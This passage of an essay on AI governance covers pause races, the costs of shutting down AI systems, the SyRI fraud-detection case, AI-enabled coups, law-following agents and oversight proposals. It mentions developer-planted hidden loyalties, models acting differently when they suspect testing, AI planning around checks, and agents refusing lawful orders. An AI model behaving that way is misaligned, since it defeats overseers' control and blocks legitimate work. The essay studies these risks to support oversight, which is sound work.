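Both countries do better by stopping together if *p* is above about 2.4 per cent. But if *p* is below about 9.1 per cent, each would gain by secretly continuing after the other had stopped. Above 9.1 per cent, neither would want to cheat, but each would still race if it expected the other to. The shared interest Browne describes can therefore be real but insufficient, because each side needs to see that the other has stopped. The example also leaves out that racing probably makes accidents more likely, which would strengthen the case for an agreement.

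Companies face much the same problem. In September 2026 the leaders of major AI laboratories said that development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the UN to act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said earlier that they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Under a national law, American companies would no longer have to fear that their American competitors would carry on. The law would not restrain Chinese competitors, however, and Casar acknowledges that some in the industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

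The United States and China look unlikely at present to reach an agreement that they could verify. Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his UN speech the same week. China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington that week, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which suggests how little the two countries had already agreed. Verification looks more promising technically, at least for a high cap. Inspectors could look for the few sites large enough to reach 10²⁷ operations, count their chips and compare the total with manufacturers' sales. They would be much less likely to find every site that could reach 10²⁵.

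*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that states may restrain each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. This might deter a race for a while, but each state would need to know what its rivals are building, and a mistaken act of sabotage could start a war.

### The benefits a pause would delay

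A pause can also harm people by delaying something useful. Suppose it delays a treatment by one year, and the treatment would have saved 100,000 lives that year. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would be 80,000 times as bad, so on a simple count the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of that catastrophe by more than one in 80,000. That threshold is so low that the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction that anyone could link to human extinction. The calculation also assumes that the pause reduces the risk, but it could increase the risk if it moved the work to a less careful country.

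The loss would be smaller if the limits exempted narrower systems. Casar hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs, and a program that only predicts how a drug binds to a protein poses little danger of taking over a government. General models are the hard cases, because the abilities that make them useful in medicine also make them useful for designing weapons. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

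### When switching off costs too much

Even a system well below any of these thresholds can become impossible to stop in practice. In an earlier example, a full shutdown was compared with an incident that would cause $10 billion in damage. If the shutdown costs $200 million, it is better than doing nothing when the danger is more than 2 per cent likely to be real. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on the system and a shutdown would cost $6 billion, officials would need to be more than 60 per cent sure. They would have the same legal power but would wait much longer before using it.

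*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how competition can make society dependent on AI. A company that lets AI make more of its decisions works faster and more cheaply, and its competitors must follow or lose business. As the systems take on more of the work, people understand less of it and find it harder to take back. Armed forces have an even stronger incentive, because a commander who insists on human decisions may lose to an enemy who doesn't. A general could hardly switch off a faulty air-defence system during an attack.

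*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to society as a whole. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of that work, they would have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system rebelled. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, would have more to fear from losing those companies than from a strike. These changes could also reinforce each other, as companies used their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them.

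Critics can fairly ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems did what they wanted. Voters could ask those systems to warn them about a bad law and help them oppose it. The best reply is that even if everyone sees the danger, no one may be able to stop alone, as with the race between countries. Another objection is that people can keep power without working. Politicians court pensioners, who do no paid work, because they vote and own property. This is somewhat reassuring, but pensioners live in a state that still depends on other people's work, and nobody has seen what happens to voting rights in a state that doesn't.

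The argument is also much weaker as a case for permanent disempowerment than as a case for dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how all of these would disappear. Protecting them is therefore something useful a government can do now.

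### Keeping a way to manage without it

Suppose a ministry's AI system pays benefits to 2 million people a month. An official can process 40 claims a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days, so replacing the system would take 2,500 officials. The ministry has kept only 300, who could process 240,000 claims a month. If it switched the system off with no other plan, nearly nine in ten claimants would go unpaid.

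A fallback can do less than the system it replaces. The ministry could pay everyone the same amount as last month and have its officials deal only with changes. If 5 per cent of claimants report a change and 60,000 people make a new claim, the officials would have 160,000 cases, which would take them a little over 13 working days. Some payments would be wrong, and the ministry would have to be lenient about recovering them. But for the cost of 300 salaries, the minister could switch the system off and keep payments going.

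Such a plan needs to be practised regularly. ControlAI's draft would require the government to plan for keeping public services and critical infrastructure running if someone built a superintelligent system, and to test the plans at least every six months. The same duty would make sense for ordinary AI in essential services. A test might involve switching the system off for a day without warning staff, since an exercise that everyone has prepared for would miss problems such as an expired password or a missing list of claimants. Regular practice would also help officials keep skills they can lose when a machine does their work.

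Having several suppliers helps only if they can fail separately. In June 2026, an agency that used two suppliers would have lost both if each had built its product on Anthropic's Fable 5. An agency should ask which model and which cloud company each product depends on. It should also give the second supplier some real cases every week, because a supplier that has never handled the agency's data would be little help in an emergency.

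All this costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a finance ministry looking for savings will notice 300 officials whose work a computer could do. Legislators could protect them by allowing an agency to use AI to run an essential service only if it had shown that it could run the service without the system for, say, 30 days.

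## Making those who control the algorithms answer to the public

Even when a government controls its AI systems, because it can switch them off and manage without them, the public may have little control over the government. Dutch ministers could start and stop their fraud-detection system SyRI as they chose, but in 2020 a court found that the law authorizing it violated the right to private life.

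### What SyRI did and why it ended

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined files that public bodies held separately and searched them for people worth investigating for fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, fines, taxes, property, debts, benefits and health insurance. Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax service, among others, could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. The labour inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which was for searching whole neighbourhoods.

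A foundation replaced the names in the records with codes and checked the records against the risk model, a set of indicators fixed in advance. It then decoded the records of anyone the model flagged. Analysts at the inspectorate decided whom to report for investigation, and a report could stay in a register for two years.

Officials controlled SyRI fairly well by the standard of the four abilities. Analysts could discard false hits, the minister could end a project, and staff had four weeks to destroy the data of anyone they cleared. But nobody had to tell residents that the government had analysed their data, or even that it had reported them as a fraud risk. The law required only a notice in the official gazette, and residents had to ask to find out whether the register held a report on them.

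Several civil society groups and two individuals sued in March 2018. The court agreed with the government that fraud was costing hundreds of millions of euros a year, that there was a pressing need to fight it, and that the state should use new technology to do so. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between that interest and people's private lives. The government had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used only a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. In February 2020 they held that SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the provisions behind it had no binding effect.

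The government did not appeal. It was already preparing a broader law, which critics called "Super SyRI", to let certain partnerships of public bodies pool personal data to fight crime and fraud. The Dutch Senate passed it in 2024. The new law may be consistent with the judgment, because the court objected to SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards, not to linking data as such. But the SyRI law had been in force for six years when the court ruled, and it took a lawsuit for the public to learn how little of the system it could check.

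### Rulers who need fewer people

The Dutch government accepted the ruling, but a government that wants to ignore its courts has usually needed many other people to cooperate, such as police officers to make the arrests and clerks to change the records. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A developer, or someone working for one, might give a system a hidden loyalty before the government buys it. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or hack its opponents.

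Suppose a president wants to delete opposition voters from the electoral roll. The job needs 200 clerks, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist (these figures are invented). If the clerks decide independently, the chance that all 200 comply and keep quiet is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent. If 200 copies of one model do the work instead, they will probably all decide the same way. In that case, with the same 2 per cent chance of refusal, the president has a 98 per cent chance of success.

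The calculation overstates how likely human officials are to refuse, since they watch each other and have often carried out terrible orders together. The argument also depends on how much human work AI can replace. A president whose AI agents ran every ministry would still need people to clear a public square, at least until machines could do that too. Yet a model that reliably refused to delete the voters would refuse all 200 times, which no civil service could guarantee. How developers build the few models that governments use therefore matters a great deal.

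### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should obey their users "only within the bounds of the law". They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". The law would give the agents themselves duties to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and would require developers to design agents that meet those duties. They think this matters most in government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards.

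Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which works for a speed limit but not for a concept like reasonable force. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

Such an agent might have stopped Robodebt by reporting, before any letters went out, that income averaging conflicted with the legislation. SyRI is a harder case because parliament had authorised it. An agent that followed the statute would have run SyRI for all six years, while one that refused in 2014 would have overruled parliament based on its own view of a fair balance, a question on which even the court gave the state some leeway.

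Existing law may also be poorly suited to AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale, and that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI system. For example, a police officer may lawfully look up one car's owner, but an agent that looked up the owner of every car parked outside a mosque might not break any existing rule either.

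Mistaken refusals would be common even with a good agent. Suppose a ministry gives its agents a million orders a year, 100 of them unlawful, and the agents refuse 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 0.5 per cent of the lawful ones (again invented figures):

- Correct refusals: 100 × 0.95 = 95.
- Mistaken refusals: 999,900 × 0.005 = about 5,000.

About 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes, so the ministry would need some way to overrule them, and whoever had that power would effectively decide what is lawful. A minister could use it to overrule correct refusals too, so the safeguard would fail when it was most needed. Giving the power to the developer would let a private company veto the orders of an elected government. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they can be slow, as in the SyRI case, which took almost two years.

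A workable compromise might be for a duty judge, independent of the ministry, to rule on disputed orders within a day. The 5,095 refusals come to about 20 per working day. A small legal staff could sort these and send the judge only the serious ones. The agent would wait for a ruling before doing anything irreversible. In an emergency, a minister could proceed without a ruling, but would have to authorize the action by name and in writing.

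The proposal also assumes that developers can build agents that will keep following the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that alignment research undermines this assumption. A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse an unlawful order and carry it out later. The government could also retrain the model or buy a more obedient one, so someone outside the executive would have to check which model the ministries were running.

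### A state that is too weak or too strong

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) relates these dangers to the "narrow corridor" theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that is too weak can't protect anyone's rights, and people can't protect their rights against a state that is too strong.

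AI could push a country out of the corridor by making the state either too weak or too powerful. Criminals and companies could use it to hide money or overwhelm regulators with millions of agents. A government could use it to watch everyone cheaply. Bullock and colleagues use Tesla's driving software as an example of strict enforcement. The software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which police officers generally tolerate, but the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall it in 2022. If machines enforced every rule this strictly, people would lose the leniency that makes many laws bearable, although legislators might fix bad laws sooner.

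Bullock and colleagues are most worried about centralisation. If a ministry's work moves from thousands of officials to one system, whoever directs that system directs the ministry. They recommend technologies that protect privacy, AI systems that can explain their decisions, a continuing role for human officials and new ways for citizens to take part in government. Their advice is sensible but rather general, and they don't say who would stop a government that ignored it.

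The corridor picture is also a little misleading because it treats the strength of the state as a single quantity. A state needs power over AI developers to inspect a data centre or halt a dangerous model, but reading people's messages or linking their tax and health records takes power over citizens. Legislators can grant the first without the second. They should be more suspicious of measures that combine the two, such as a rule that lets officials read everyone's chatbot conversations to detect misuse.

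Better technology does not necessarily make a weak state stronger. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model identified bogus companies and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department was still slow to act, because it had no clear procedure for following up the results.

### Regulators who depend on the companies

A regulator of frontier models needs people who understand them, and most of those people work for the developers, used to, or may want to later. It also needs the developers to give it access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute could test a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release only because Anthropic supplied that version. An institute in that position has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody mentions it. A government that relies on the company's models also has a reason to hope that the institute finds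 nothing serious.

The American testing centre has very little money. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), a newsletter of 30 November by a critic of the administration's policy, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Britain started the forerunner of its institute with an initial £100 million in 2023, so a government can evidently afford more. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and its tests are secret and voluntary. The government has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

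If an expert costs $400,000 a year with equipment (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 25 experts and leaves nothing for computing power. If each transcript took two minutes to read, 25 people working 1,600 hours a year would need nearly eight years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic had Claude review. A regulator would also have to use AI, and would probably have to buy it from one of the companies it was checking.

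More money would not make a regulator independent of the government. Kornbluh notes that the US Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Kornbluh favours an expert agency with its own source of funding, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But in 2025 the bureau's acting head, chosen by the president, declined its next instalment of funding and told staff to stop most of their work.

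Another of Kornbluh's suggestions seems stronger. Congress could write default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, as it once did for hazardous waste. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model above a certain capability until the agency had published a safety standard for it. An agency head could then no longer help the industry by doing nothing. The law could also let citizens and state attorneys general sue, so that enforcement did not depend entirely on one official.

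### A named owner, an outside stop and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures aimed mainly at frontier developers, although they want ministries and armed forces to adopt them too.

The first is a named owner for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record lists who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The outcome is added later. A public summary names the owner, but the challengers' names stay confidential so that junior staff can object safely. Later reviews judge the decision rather than the result, because people blamed for every bad result learn to avoid difficult cases. A surgeon, for example, can keep the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

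Each AI agent would also have an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. In a survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the survey as a rough guide.

The second measure is an outside supervisor with the power to stop certain actions. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees, but the evaluators could only observe and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give the supervisor money from a fund shared by all the developers, and authority to halt very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and agents operating outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent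 body, with a deadline at each step. The developer could not dismiss the person with the power to halt these actions.

Oversight works only if supervisors use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can review those too.

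The third measure is two published figures for each new generation of a model: how long the developer took to build it, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. In an invented example, a developer takes 120 days to build each generation and starts the next one immediately, while a single team takes 150 days to review each.

| Generation | Ready | Check finished | Delay |
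|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 120 | Day 270 | 150 days |
| 2 | Day 240 | Day 420 | 180 days |
| 3 | Day 360 | Day 570 | 210 days |
| 5 | Day 600 | Day 870 | 270 days |

In this example, the seventh generation has been ready for a month by the time the team finishes checking the fifth. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". A second team would clear it, but the results for each model would still take 150 days. The figures are a warning sign that the developer is building on models nobody has finished examining, but they do not measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Each developer would also publish a rule listing the checks it must complete before taking the next step.

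For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish their decision records, the two figures, the rule, and a list of who holds which powers. Later, contracts and eventually law would give someone outside the company the power to call a stop. The plan is attractive because a developer could start next week without waiting for its rivals, but until a contract or law exists, nobody outside the company could stop anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they would presumably benefit if the idea caught on.

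To restrain a state, the design needs a change: a supervisor who watches a ministry should answer to parliament or the courts, because a minister who can appoint and dismiss the supervisor also controls whether the system is stopped. The data protection authority officially supervised SyRI, but campaigners brought the case that ended it. With a public record, they would have learned much earlier who had chosen each neighbourhood and on what evidence.

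### What fifty older mechanisms can show

To support their design, Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty precedents for letting someone say no or check another person's work. They use fourteen to illustrate the role of people inside an organisation who can refuse, thirteen for outside checks, ten for having enough time to check, five for the value of publicity, and eight for the whole argument. The list includes the British jury that has tested the Royal Mint's coins since 1282, and NASA's use of a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to verify critical software.

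Bankers, engineers and medieval kings faced very different problems but arrived at similar arrangements, which suggests that the need for an independent check is not limited to one field. Some of these arrangements failed. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

But the labels do not record whether a mechanism worked, or how places without it fared. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the entries themselves, and checks that people abandoned as useless are less likely to be remembered. A few entries are stories or sayings, such as Ulysses tied to the mast. The researchers accept that the list is illustrative, not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. They also note that an AI system, unlike a batch of coins, may read the rules of the check and plan around them.

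They nonetheless claim that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The labels cannot show this either, because they don't record how the mechanisms began, and several entries are evidence against it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on missile inspections together, and American carmakers must recall dangerous cars because Congress passed a law. The claim matters because the plan relies on one developer going first.

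The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is better evidence for paying supervisors from a common fund than all fifty examples, because it compared factories with and without the change. A government could test the other measures similarly. For example, it could require named owners and expiry dates for AI agents in a randomly chosen half of its agencies, and after a year count the forgotten agents still running in each half.
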